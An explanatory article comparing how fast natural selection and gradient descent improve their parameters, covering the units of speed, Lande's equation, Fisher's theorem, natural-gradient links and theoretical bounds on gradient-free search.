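# How fast biological evolution works compared with gradient descent, and how the ratio is estimated

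## The two processes and the units in which their speed is measured

Natural selection and gradient descent both improve a large set of adjustable quantities through a long series of small changes. Natural selection acts on genes over generations and is the main way organisms adapt to their surroundings. Gradient descent acts on the numbers inside an artificial neural network, and engineers use it to train nearly all current AI systems. Published estimates of how much faster gradient descent works range from a modest factor to a billion or more.

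Some of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from the choice of unit. A biologist who counts generations and an engineer who counts arithmetic operations can both be right and still give answers many orders of magnitude apart. The evidence comes from mathematical theory, experiments with evolving networks, measurements on wild and laboratory populations, and counts of total computation. We will take each kind in turn after explaining the two processes and the units.

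### Natural selection

The genome is an organism's complete set of DNA, the molecule that carries hereditary instructions. A gene is a stretch of that DNA, and many genes exist in more than one variant. New variants arise by mutation, when a copying error or chemical damage alters the DNA, and offspring may inherit the change. A useful mutation is no more likely to occur because the organism would benefit from it. Sexual species also get variety from recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes, which can bring useful variants together in one individual but can also split up combinations that worked well. Asexual organisms avoid such splitting because they pass on the whole genome more or less intact, as Grimmer (2026) notes in *Direct From Darwin*.

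*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave in 1970: individuals in a population must differ, the differences must affect survival and reproduction, and offspring must resemble their parents in those respects. The third condition restricts selection to heritable variation. Muscle gained through exercise may help its owner, but the owner's children do not inherit it. Fitness is an individual's expected reproductive success, and a generation is one round of reproduction and selection.

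The arithmetic for a single gene gives a sense of the pace. Suppose that a share p of the population carries a variant with a relative reproductive advantage s, the selection coefficient. Arthur gives the standard result for the change in p over one generation:

Δp = sp(1 − p) / (1 + sp)

With s = 0.01, carriers of the variant leave 1% more offspring on average. The variant's share grows by about a quarter of a percentage point in one generation if half the population carries it, but by only about a hundredth of a percentage point if 1% do. The spread is slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end. Going from 1% to 99% takes about 920 generations, or about 18,000 years for a species with a 20-year generation. Many genes can spread at the same time, so the genome as a whole can change faster than this.

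Fitness is an expected number of offspring, and the actual number varies by chance. A well-adapted animal may drown before it breeds. Biologists call the resulting random changes in gene frequencies genetic drift. Drift is strongest in small populations, where a few accidents have a large effect on the next generation, and it can carry a variant with no advantage to fixation, the point at which every member of the population has it. Grimmer recounts a long dispute over how much drift matters. Ronald Fisher held that in a large, well-mixed population chance averages out and selection steadily increases fitness. Sewall Wright argued that such a population would stay on any minor peak of fitness it reached, and that drift allowed small, partly isolated groups to cross the valleys of lower fitness between peaks.

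### Gradient descent

An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that chain, mostly the weights of connections between units. N is the number of parameters. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from a Chinese AI company, lists 1.6 trillion parameters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of two language models.

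Training needs a number that measures how badly the model performs, the loss. For a language model the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient is a list of N slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter alone increases slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short way downhill:

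new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that is multiplied by the slope to give the length of the move. In a toy model with a single parameter θ and a loss of θ², the loss at θ = 3 is 9 and the slope is 6. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update moves θ to 2.4 and the loss falls to 5.76. The slope there is 4.8, so the next move is shorter. In a real network, each update changes all N parameters at once, usually with refinements that carry over part of the previous move or rescale the step for different parameters.

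Backpropagation makes it practical to compute the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter. *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (García Fernández, Ahmad and van Gerven, 2025) describes it as two passes. The forward pass runs the network on some data and stores the intermediate values. The backward pass starts from the loss and goes back through the same operations, applying the chain rule of calculus at each one to find the slopes. The computation required grows roughly in line with that of the forward pass, and no separate run is needed for each parameter.

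Computing the exact gradient would still require a pass through the entire data set for every update. Engineers instead draw a random sample, called a minibatch, and use its gradient as an estimate. This is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of the method. A minibatch can be large. One batch for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, held about 3.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which *The Life of a Token* (2026) equates to some 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*. The largest batches for DeepSeek-V4-Pro held 94.4 million tokens, or about 750 copies. At that batch size, its 33 trillion training tokens would take roughly 350,000 updates. The actual number was somewhat higher because the early batches were smaller.

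### What each process has to work with

Backpropagation is possible because the network is a known formula whose every operation can be inspected. No such formula connects a genome to a number of offspring, and no mechanism traces an early death back to the genes responsible. Selection acts only through differences in how many offspring individuals leave. If an animal with one harmful mutation and ten helpful ones dies before breeding, all eleven disappear with it. Selection can separate helpful mutations from harmful ones only statistically, across many individuals that carry them in different combinations.

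An old example, which Arthur analyses in detail, shows the value of finer feedback. A combination lock has 23 letter wheels and one correct phrase. A person who tries one random combination per second, and learns only whether the whole phrase is right, can expect to need about 10^25 years. If each wheel locks in place as soon as it shows the correct letter, about ten minutes is enough. The second lock gives separate feedback on each wheel, much as a gradient gives a separate slope for each parameter. Natural selection falls between the two. Fitness is a single score for the whole organism, but heredity preserves partial successes, so a population never has to find the whole solution at once.

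Zeroth-order optimisers work under a similar restriction, using only measured values of the loss and never a computed gradient. Genetic algorithms, as García Fernández and colleagues describe them, keep a population of candidate solutions, choose the fitter ones as parents, and create new candidates by crossing and mutating them. An evolution strategy tries many random perturbations of all the parameters at once, then shifts the parameters towards the perturbations that scored well. These methods allow the closest thing to a controlled comparison with gradient descent, because they can train the same network on the same task.

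Grimmer disputes the description of evolution as "gradient-free", arguing that the label reflects the habits of programmers, who use evolutionary methods mainly when they cannot compute a gradient. Grimmer adds that the standard equations for measurable traits already describe a population climbing a slope of fitness. This is compatible with the difference above, because a population can move uphill on average even though no part of it contains a list of slopes. The remaining question is how many lives it takes to find the uphill direction.

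The loss function normally stays the same throughout a training run, whereas fitness changes with climate, rivals and parasites. A population that evolves quickly to keep up with its parasites may show little net improvement by any fixed measure, and a comparison of speeds will then underestimate how fast selection works.

### Five units of speed

The speed ratio is the progress gradient descent makes divided by the progress an evolutionary process makes, in a stated unit. Five units are in common use.

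| Unit | For natural selection | For gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Step | One generation | One update |
| Evaluation | The life and reproduction of one individual | One measurement of the loss |
| Bit | Information that selection adds to the genome | Information that training adds to the parameters |
| FLOP (one floating-point arithmetic operation) | An estimate that depends on what the analyst counts as computation | One operation on a chip |
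| Year | Calendar time | Calendar time |

A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely answers is correct. Unlike the other units, bits can measure progress itself, as the number of bits that each generation or gradient update adds. FLOPs are easy to count for a training run but very hard to count for evolution, where the total depends on whether the analyst includes only nervous systems, whole bodies, or the environment too.

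The speed ratio between two methods can depend on the unit even when they produce the same result. Consider a network with one million parameters. Backpropagation finds its gradient with one forward and one backward pass. Another method changes each parameter slightly, one at a time, and measures the loss again. This takes one evaluation per parameter, or two in the more accurate version that García Fernández and colleagues describe. Like selection, this method uses only measured scores, though it is not evolutionary. Both methods lead to nearly the same update, so the speed ratio per step is about 1. Per evaluation, gradient descent with backpropagation is faster by a factor of up to a million. In elapsed time, the ratio could be close to 1 again if a million machines ran all the evaluations at once.

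Living populations already have that kind of parallelism. A million animals live over the same years, so one generation is one step and a million evaluations. An estimate that divides by steps will therefore differ from one that divides by evaluations by a factor equal to the population size, even if both make the same biological assumptions.

### One generation against one update

The difference in speed is most striking in calendar time. A human generation of 20 years lasts about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, so a training run that makes one update every 10 seconds would make about 60 million updates per generation.

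The length of a generation and the time per update are both round numbers. Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues (2023), in *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years*, estimated parents' ages from the pattern of mutations in present-day genomes. They found an average generation of 26.9 years, and 20 to 21 years in the ancestors of populations outside Africa. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* uses 25 years, the approximate median for great apes and humans. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports training a model with 3 billion parameters for about 10,000 updates in 2 days and 23 hours on 16 processors, or 26 seconds per update. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) assumes an optimistic 2.1 seconds per update for a model with 70 billion parameters on about 6,000 processors. At these speeds,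 20 years would hold between 25 million and 300 million updates.

The choice of species matters far more. Mice can have a generation as short as two months, according to *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems*, which lowers the count to about half a million updates per generation. For a bacterium that divides every 20 minutes, the count is 120.

No one trains a model for a human generation. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* calculates that a hypothetical run of 340 million updates would last 22.6 years, and gives this as an example of a plan too slow to carry out. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main training of a model with 32 billion parameters took about 47 days. At 10 seconds per update, the 350,000 updates of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 40 days, so about 180 such runs would fit one after another into a 20-year generation.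 Individual brains also learn a great deal in those 20 years, which *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) treats as a process separate from selection.

The figure of 60 million does not measure how much a generation or an update achieves. A generation can slightly shift the frequencies of thousands of gene variants at once, and an update can slightly shift a trillion parameters. Even when comparing two computer programs, the relative size of their steps depends largely on settings. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) compares gradient descent with a program that makes random mutations to a small network and keeps those that do not raise the loss. In one numerical test, the evolutionary program needed about ten steps to match one step of gradient descent. That ratio depended on the mutation scale chosen for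 the test.

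## When natural selection follows a gradient

The equations that describe a population climbing a slope of fitness come from quantitative genetics, the study of traits such as height or milk yield that vary continuously and depend on many genes. The simplest is the breeder's equation, which predicts how far one round of selection will move the average of a trait:

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the parents' average trait value minus the whole population's. R is the response, the next generation's average minus the average of the whole population before selection. The heritability h² is A/P, where P is the total variance of the trait and A is the additive genetic variance, the part that offspring reliably inherit. Suppose the plants in a field average 100 cm and a breeder keeps seed only from plants that average 110 cm. If h² is 0.4, the next generation should average 104 cm.

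The other 6 cm came from good soil, light and luck, which seeds do not carry. In the basic model, each plant's height is the sum of an inherited part with variance A and an independent environmental part with variance E, so the total variance is P = A + E. If both parts follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), the best estimate of the inherited part of a plant's extra height is A/P times that extra height, whether the plant stands 2 cm or 20 cm above average. Averaging this estimate over the chosen parents gives the breeder's equation. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* (Houchmandzadeh, 2013) points out that the equation relies strongly on a normal distribution of the parents' genotypes, which no one can observe directly. It derives another linear equation that holds for any distribution of genotypes, but only if fitness is a bell-shaped function of the trait.

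### From the breeder's equation to Lande's equation

The breeder's equation does not look like a gradient step, but it becomes one after a regrouping that *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* sets out:

R = (A/P) × S = A × (S/P) = Aβ

The selection gradient β is the slope of the straight line that best relates relative fitness to the trait, where relative fitness is an individual's fitness divided by the population's mean. If height in the field has a total variance of 200 cm² and an additive genetic variance of 80 cm², β is 10/200, or 0.05 per cm. Each extra centimetre is associated with 5% more offspring, relative to the average plant. Multiplying the additive genetic variance by β gives the same response as before, 80 × 0.05 = 4 cm.

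With a normal distribution, β is also the slope of a landscape. Let r(z) be the expected number of offspring of an individual with trait value z. Mean fitness W is the average of r(z) over a bell curve centred on the population's mean, m. Shifting the centre of the curve slightly changes its height at each z in proportion to (z − m)/P. The slope of W with respect to m is therefore the covariance of r and z divided by P. Dividing by W gives

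d(ln W)/dm = S/P = β

In other words, β is the rate at which the logarithm of mean fitness rises as the mean trait rises. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, define it this way and call the resulting equation the key theoretical tool for studying the evolution of measurable traits. Russell Lande gave the form for several traits in 1979. It stands here under the update rule for gradient descent, with η for the learning rate:

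change in parameters = −η × gradient of the loss

change in mean traits = G × gradient of ln W

G, the additive genetic covariance matrix, is a square table with each trait's additive genetic variance on the diagonal and the genetic covariances between pairs of traits in the other cells. Two traits covary if, for example, the same genes affect both.

| Part of the equation | Gradient descent | Lande's equation |
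|---|---|---|
| What moves | The parameters of one network | The average traits of a population |
| Slope | Of the loss, followed downhill | Of log mean fitness, followed uphill |
| Multiplier | η, usually one number | G, a table of variances and covariances |
| Where the multiplier comes from | An engineer chooses it | The population's existing variation fixes it |
| How the slope enters | Backpropagation computes it | Individuals leave different numbers of offspring |

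G therefore acts as a learning rate that differs by direction. Take two traits, such as arm length and leg length, each with a genetic variance of 1 and a genetic covariance of 0.5. Suppose longer arms improve fitness and leg length makes no difference, so that the selection gradient is (0.1, 0). Lande's equation gives

change in arm length = 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1

change in leg length = 0.5 × 0.1 + 1 × 0 = 0.05

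When selection favours longer arms but not longer legs, legs lengthen too, because some of the genes that lengthen arms also lengthen legs. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 would change only arm length.

The covariance also makes the population evolve faster in some directions than in others. A gradient of (0.1, 0.1) moves the traits by (0.15, 0.15), whereas an equally steep gradient of (0.1, −0.1) moves them by only (0.05, −0.05). Both limbs therefore lengthen together three times as fast as one lengthens while the other shortens. The usual name for the direction with the most genetic variation is the "genetic line of least resistance" (Kopp and Matuszewski). The population cannot evolve in a direction that has no genetic variation, however steep the gradient.

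The formula for the spread of a single gene, Δp = sp(1 − p)/(1 + sp), is a gradient step too. Mean fitness is 1 + sp, and the slope of its logarithm with respect to p is s/(1 + sp). The remaining factor, p(1 − p), is the variance of a quantity that equals 1 in carriers and 0 in everyone else. *Adaptive landscapes, genetic distance and the evolution of quantitative characters* (Barton and Turelli, 1987) derives the same form for a gene with any number of variants. A variant spreads fastest when about half the population carries it, because the variance is largest there. With s = 0.01, the slope stays close to 0.01 at every frequency, but the variance is 0.25 when half the population carries the variant and 0.0099 when 1% do.

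### Where the gradient picture breaks down

Lande's equation gives the step for one generation. Predicting a hundred generations requires each generation's G, and selection can change G. According to Barton and Turelli, artificial selection experiments suggest that genetic variance stays roughly constant in the short term. Over longer periods, the equation cannot predict the variance. The common assumption that the mean can move without changing the variance holds only if the effects of the variants at each gene are distributed symmetrically. Rare variants break this condition. A useful variant that spreads from 1% to 50% contributes about 25 times as much variance as before, and it contributes none once it reaches fixation.

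For selection to follow the gradient of ln W, an individual's fitness must also depend on its own traits and not on how common those traits are. For example, a tree that is taller than its neighbours gets more light, so selection favours height. But if every tree grows taller, none gains any light and all have used wood to grow longer trunks. Mean fitness falls, even though being taller than the neighbours is still an advantage and β still measures that advantage as a regression slope.

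Barton and Turelli add that selection must be weak and recombination fast enough to keep genes nearly independent. They are cautious even about simple cases, and suggest that biologists may generally have to settle for a crude approximation of the genetics underlying a changing trait.

### Fisher's theorem and the Price equation

In the example of arms and legs, the gain in log mean fitness is the sum of each trait's gradient times its movement, 0.1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.01, so mean fitness rises by about 1%. The additive genetic variance in relative fitness that the two traits produce is also 0.01. Ronald Fisher made this equality a general rule, the fundamental theorem of natural selection. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) states that the part of the change in mean fitness due to natural selection equals the additive genetic variance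 in fitness.

The qualification "due to natural selection" carries much of the meaning. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, derives the theorem by treating mean fitness as a sum over genes of each gene's frequency p times its average effect on fitness b. The change over a generation then has two parts:

change in mean fitness = b·Δp + p′·Δb

where p′ is the new frequency and the dot means "multiply gene by gene and add up". Fisher's theorem covers only the first part, in which frequencies change and effects stay fixed. A colder climate, a new parasite or a new genetic background changes the effects, and the loss can outweigh the gain. Frank notes that Fisher insisted in 1941 that he had never written about the evolution of mean fitness as a whole. Barton and Turelli do reach the stronger conclusion that mean fitness never falls under selection, but only for constant relative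 fitnesses and under their other assumptions. Grafen's fuller equation for the total change includes worsening environments, crowding, new variation from mutation and the effect of selection that favours intermediate traits.

Fisher's theorem comes closest to a law of speed for natural selection, but the speed it gives depends on the population's genetic variance in fitness. A population with twice the variance gains twice as much fitness per generation, and the theorem does not determine how much variance there will be.

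George Price found a more general identity, which covers any trait and any cause of change. Let w be relative fitness, with an average of 1, and let Δz be the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring. Then

change in mean trait = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

where Cov is the covariance and E the average over parents. Suppose half the population has a trait value of 0 and a relative fitness of 0.9, and half has a value of 2 and a relative fitness of 1.1. The covariance is 0.1. If offspring fall 0.02 short of their parents on average, the mean rises by 0.08. The Price equation needs no bell curves and no weak selection, because it follows from the definition of an average. For the same reason, it cannot predict anything without further information about fitness and inheritance.

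### One form for selection and learning algorithms

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses this identity to write natural selection and most learning algorithms in one form:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ stands for mean traits or parameters. The force f is the slope of performance, and the metric M is a table that stretches or shrinks movement in different directions. The bias b covers changes that do not come directly from the slope, and ξ is noise.

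The derivation starts with the Price equation's covariance between fitness and a trait, which equals the variance of the trait times the slope of fitness on the trait. With many traits, this product becomes Mf, where M is the covariance matrix. This is Lande's equation again, for the case where offspring inherit all the variation. The other Price term becomes b. Frank then lets the population shrink towards a single point. The regression slopes become ordinary gradients, but the covariances vanish, so M must come from something else. In gradient descent, M is the learning rate, which is the same in every direction. In Newton's method, M is the inverse of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which gives long steps where the landscape is nearly straight and short ones where it bends sharply. Momentum, the part of a previous move that many optimisers carry over, is part of b. Adam,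 a widely used optimiser, combines momentum with a separate step scale for each parameter.

Frank is explicit that this law is a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis. It therefore fits a slow optimiser as well as a fast one. The law is useful for showing where the processes differ, and the largest difference is in M. Engineers can choose M, but a population has to work with the variation it has. Selection also uses up that variation, fastest in the directions where selection is strongest, and mutation may take a long time to restore it. Frank contrasts this with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that continually adjusts the covariance of its random perturbations to keep enough variety to go on moving.

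In the 2026 paper, Frank goes further and compares selection with backpropagation, arguing that selection implicitly traces reproductive success back to particular genes. This accurately describes what happens on average, since a gene's frequency changes by exactly its covariance with relative fitness. The comparison does not extend to the resources each process needs, because a population gets its covariances only from the lives and deaths of many individuals.

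### Natural gradients and Newton steps

Barton and Turelli measure distance by the inverse of G, which makes a movement count as longer if the population has little variation in that direction. Selection takes the steepest path by this measure, though not always by ordinary distance. In the example of arms and legs, selection's move of (0.1, 0.05) and the plain gradient step of (0.1, 0) both achieve a 1% gain. Selection's move has an ordinary length of 0.112, compared with 0.1 for the gradient step, but by Barton and Turelli's measure the lengths are 0.1 and about 0.115.

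In machine learning, such a step is called a natural gradient step. It follows the direction that improves the average score most for a given change in a probability distribution. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (Otwinowski and LaMont, 2019) shows that selection on a very large population, without mutation or drift, follows the natural gradient exactly. Each variant grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its fitness minus the mean fitness. If the traits are normally distributed, their mean moves at a rate of Σ times the gradient of mean fitness, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the traits.

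They then follow the population over a longer bout of selection of length t, during which the variance also changes. On a landscape whose curvature does not vary, the total movement is

change in mean = (Σ₀⁻¹/t + C)⁻¹ × gradient

where Σ₀ is the starting covariance and C is the curvature of the fitness peak. With one trait, a starting variance of 1, a curvature of 1 and a peak 2 units away, the mean moves 1 unit by t = 1 and 1.8 units by t = 9. As t grows, the movement approaches 2 units, which is the jump that Newton's method would make. Meanwhile the variance falls to 0.5 and then to 0.1.

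A Newton step can be much better than a plain gradient step. Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 100 in another. Gradient descent with a single learning rate is unstable in the steeper direction if the rate exceeds 0.02. At a rate of 0.01, it needs about 460 updates to cover 99% of the distance to the optimum in the flatter direction. Newton's method reaches the optimum in both directions in one step. A population with enough variety could thus make better use of its slope than plain gradient descent does. Otwinowski and LaMont also note that such a population cannot settle on a saddle point, which is a peak in some directions and a valley in others, whereas Newton's method can.

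Selection creates no new variants, and in Otwinowski and LaMont's simulations it quickly reduced the effective number of variants. When few variants are left, the normal approximation fails and selection no longer resembles Newton's method. Otwinowski and LaMont built an optimiser that holds diversity at a chosen level and tested it on functions with five dimensions. It stopped before reaching the optimum when diversity was too low, and it used many evaluations when diversity was high. Limited diversity is a greater problem when there are many parameters, because a population of 1,000 individuals can vary in at most 999 independent directions. If the problem has a million parameters, the covariance is zero in all the other directions.

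### Mutation in the limit of small steps

The models so far start with a varied population. A simpler kind starts with one genome and gets its variation from mutation. The genome is a list of continuous numbers, and a fixed function assigns it a fitness. The parent leaves one perfect copy and one mutant, and one of the two becomes the next parent. Mutations are equally likely in every direction, and the mutant's chance of becoming the next parent rises with its fitness advantage.

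If the mutation m is very small, the advantage is m multiplied by the gradient, and the mutant's chance of winning is about ½ + k × (m · gradient), where k measures how sharply selection distinguishes the two. The average movement per trial is the average of m times that chance:

average movement ≈ kσ² × gradient

where σ² is the variance of mutations along each axis. The ½ drops out because every mutation is as likely as its exact opposite. Sideways movements cancel for the same reason, and only the movement along the gradient remains. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* derives a related result for a genetic algorithm, and Otwinowski and LaMont find that in a nearly uniform population the covariance of mutations takes the place of the covariance of traits.

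The argument extends to whole populations if mutations are so rare that each one either reaches fixation or disappears before the next arises. The chance of winning then becomes the chance of fixation, which can be very low. Otwinowski and LaMont cite a standard model in which a variant with a 1% advantage has a 99% chance of dying out.

Real populations carry many new mutations at once, and in an asexual species these compete because useful mutations in different lineages cannot combine. With recombination, if genes mix thoroughly and every mutation has a tiny effect, each mutation spreads or disappears almost independently of the rest. The mutations that reach fixation over any period then add up, on average, to movement along the gradient. This version of the argument assumes that the population does not split into species, and it still needs a fixed fitness function. If mutations are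 biased towards some directions, the average movement tilts towards them.

### Why a shared direction does not fix the speed

These derivations fall short of proving that natural selection is equivalent to stochastic gradient descent under the right assumptions, though some people treat them as a proof. One difference is the structure of the noise, which in stochastic gradient descent comes from the choice of training examples. Suppose two parameters have an average slope of zero, but every example that pushes one of them up also pushes the other up. Each minibatch then moves both parameters together, whereas in the mutation model they would wander independently. A defender of the equivalence can reply that real fitness is an average over many environments, and that sampling those environments might produce similar correlations, but the derivation would need an extra model of the environments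 to show this.

The step length also differs. With a fixed learning rate, gradient descent moves in proportion to the slope. The mutation model does the same if small advantages change the odds of winning only slightly. But if the fitter of the two always wins, the average step is as long on a gentle slope as on a steep one. One can still argue that selection belongs to the same broad family, since practical optimisers such as Adam also rescale their steps. But engineers don't treat the members of that family as interchangeable, partly because Adam can train a network much faster than plain gradient descent.

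The match in direction is also weaker evidence than it looks. When mutations are tiny and have no preferred direction, only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another, so any method that favours better candidates follows it on average. Nearly every local optimiser would therefore pass the test. The result still supports the modest claim that selection moves systematically uphill and does more than search at random near its starting point. However, the result is exact only for infinitesimal mutations, whereas gradient descent works in practice with fairly large steps.

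These results don't determine a speed ratio. In the mutation model, the average movement per trial is kσ² times the gradient, so mutations a tenth of the size give a hundredth of the movement in the same direction. In Lande's equation, the speed depends on G, which biologists have to measure in each population.

Lande's equation also leaves out the number of individuals, which matters for a comparison per evaluation. Barton and Turelli show that drift adds random movement with covariance G/N in each generation, where N here is the effective population size, roughly the number of breeding individuals. In the example of arms and legs, selection lengthens arms by 0.1 per generation. With 100 breeding individuals, the typical random change is also 0.1, so a single generation often moves in the wrong direction. With 10,000, the random change is typically 0.01 and the population follows the gradient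 closely, but this takes a hundred times as many individuals.

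## How much slower search without gradients is, in theory

The best-known estimate of the speed ratio is the number of parameters in the network. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped to establish backpropagation, described what he called a dumb mutation algorithm in an interview for Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). The algorithm changes one weight slightly, runs the network on a set of examples, keeps the change if the results improve, and then moves on to the next weight. Hinton said backpropagation does the same thing faster "by a factor of how many weights there are in the network", so with a billion weights it is a billion times faster.

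Hinton applied this to evolution, which can only find the effect of a change by trying it, while backpropagation computes the effect in advance for every weight at once.

The factor of a billion is a ratio of evaluations. The ratio of arithmetic operations is smaller, because a gradient update needs a backward pass as well as a forward pass. In an ordinary network, each weight takes part in about one multiplication per example in the forward pass and about two in the backward pass, one to carry the gradient to the layer below and one to find the gradient for the weight itself. An update therefore takes about as much arithmetic as three evaluations, so a ratio of a billion per evaluation becomes about 330 million per FLOP.

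A similar limit holds for any function that consists of an explicit sequence of differentiable operations. *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011) states that a program can compute all the slopes with at most four times the computation needed for the function itself. *An Accelerated Directional Derivative Method for Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2018) gives a slightly looser limit, with the extra computation equal to at most five evaluations of the function. Neither limit depends on the number of parameters. The main drawback of computing slopes this way is the memory needed to store intermediate values.

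### Changing every weight at once

Hinton's algorithm tests one weight at a time, whereas a population carries variation in many genes at once. Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, showed that testing all the weights together does not close the gap with gradient descent, at least in networks simple enough to allow an exact calculation. In these networks every input connects directly to every output, with one weight for each pair.

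They compared gradient descent with two methods that use random noise. Weight perturbation adds a little noise to every weight and measures the change in error. It then moves the weights in the direction of the noise if the error fell, or in the opposite direction if the error rose. Node perturbation adds the noise to the outputs instead. It then uses the known inputs to convert a helpful change in an output into changes in the weights that feed it.

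With each method at its best learning rate, node perturbation is slower than gradient descent by a factor equal to the number of outputs. Weight perturbation is slower than node perturbation by a factor equal to the number of inputs. One of their simulated networks had 20 inputs and 25 outputs, and so 500 weights. By their formulas, cutting its error to 1% of the starting value takes about 90 examples with gradient descent, 2,300 with node perturbation and 46,000 with weight perturbation. Weight perturbation therefore needs about 500 times as many examples as gradient descent, so Hinton's factor still applies even though every weight changes at once.

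Search without gradients is slower because only one of the 500 independent directions in which the noise can point lies along the gradient. The rest of each update is random and about 22 times (the square root of 500) as long as the useful part. Averaging away that much noise takes about 500 samples. Testing one weight at a time avoids the noise and allows a learning rate hundreds of times higher, but it takes 500 tests to cover every weight. The time the two approaches need can differ by a constant factor, but it grows in the same way with the number of weights.

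Node perturbation does better because it uses some knowledge of the network's structure. With a single output, it would be only about three times slower than gradient descent. Partial knowledge of how a system's parts affect its performance can therefore remove much of the difference in speed.

The gap also disappears, and the learning curves coincide, if all three methods use the same, very low learning rate, because the random movements then average out before they do any harm. A fair test of speed would compare each method at its own best settings, since gradient descent could have run hundreds of times faster at a higher learning rate.

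### Bounds for the worst case

Most theoretical results on how many evaluations any zeroth-order method must use concern convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate valleys where a search could get stuck. Nesterov analysed a method that measures the slope along a random direction with two evaluations, then moves along that direction in proportion to the slope. On smooth convex functions, it needs at most about N times as many steps as gradient descent.

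In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013) studied a loss that depends on a random sample of data, as in stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the method may measure the loss at two points on the same sample. After k steps, its error is proportional to √(N/k), compared with √(1/k) for a method that receives the gradient, so it needs N times as many steps to reach the same error. They proved that, in the worst case, no method based on such pairs of measurements can improve on this by more than a constant or logarithmic factor.

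The ratio is also about N for functions with sharp creases, where the slope can jump. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) compares methods that make no random choices and can use unlimited computation between evaluations. To reach an error of about 1/√N, methods with access to slopes need about N queries. The paper proves that methods with only exact function values need about N², give or take logarithmic factors. The best previous lower bound for these methods was about N, and the question had been open since 1996. The AI model GPT 5.6 Sol Pro found the proof, and Kerger verified the result with the proof checker Lean.

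These theorems suggest that Hinton's factor is unavoidable for the hardest functions in each class, but a real loss function may be much easier to search. The hard functions in Kerger's proof, for example, are maxima of N/2 linear functions, chosen so that each measured value reveals little about where the minimum is.

### Mutation and selection in an even bowl

The classical theory of evolution strategies gives a similar factor for a simple landscape, a bowl with the same curvature in every direction. The parent is a distance r from the bottom and has a loss of r²/2. Its one offspring differs from it in every parameter by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and replaces the parent if its loss is lower.

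The part of the mutation that points towards or away from the bottom has a typical length of σ, however many parameters there are. The sideways part has a length of about σ√N. In a bowl, any sideways movement leads uphill, and this movement raises the loss by about Nσ²/2. If the other part happens to point downhill, it lowers the loss by only about σr. A mutation can therefore reduce the loss overall only if σ is no larger than roughly r/N, and the gain per trial is then on the order of r²/N.

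The exact best average gain is 0.2025r²/N per trial when N is large. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum in one step, a gain of r²/2, so it is about 2.5N times faster. In *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, Whitelam (2026) uses r² as the gain from the gradient step, which gives a slowdown of N/0.2025, or about 4.9N. By either calculation, search without gradients is billions of times slower when there are a billion parameters.

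Werfel and colleagues noted that such evenly curved problems are a kind of worst case. If the loss curves strongly in only a few directions, a sideways step in most other directions barely raises the loss. Whitelam's paper gives a formula for this effect.

### Whitelam's derivation

The algorithm is the same as in the even bowl. Each trial adds an independent, normally distributed random number with standard deviation σ to every parameter, and the offspring replaces the parent if its loss is no higher. The loss can now be any smooth function, and g is the length of its gradient at the parent's position.

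The mutation can be split into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. The part along the gradient has standard deviation σ, regardless of N. If the mutation is small, only this part changes the loss, by g times its length. The offspring therefore has a lower loss than its parent whenever this part points downhill, which happens half the time. If failed trials count as zero movement, the average downhill movement per trial is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ.

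The part across the gradient has no influence on which of the two wins, but a winning offspring keeps it. Half the trials succeed, so the genome also drifts at random with a variance of σ²/2 per trial in each direction. In total,

movement per trial = −(σ/√(2π)) × (gradient / g) + random movement

Without the random part, this is normalised gradient descent, in which every step has the same length. Whitelam checked the result for a version with five offspring per generation by training a network with 241 parameters to reproduce part of a sine curve. The average loss over 480 runs closely followed that of noise-free normalised gradient descent until the slope became too shallow for the size of the mutations.

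The cost of the random movement depends on curvature. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along N perpendicular directions. Moving at random with variance v in a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by vλ/2 on average. Here v is σ²/2, so the total cost is σ²T/4, where T is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Combining this with the gain from the downhill movement gives

average change in loss per trial = −σg/√(2π) + σ²T/4

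The gain grows in proportion to σ and the cost in proportion to σ². Very small mutations therefore make little progress, and very large ones lose more from sideways movement than they gain. The best compromise is where the derivative with respect to σ is zero:

best σ = √(2/π) × g/T

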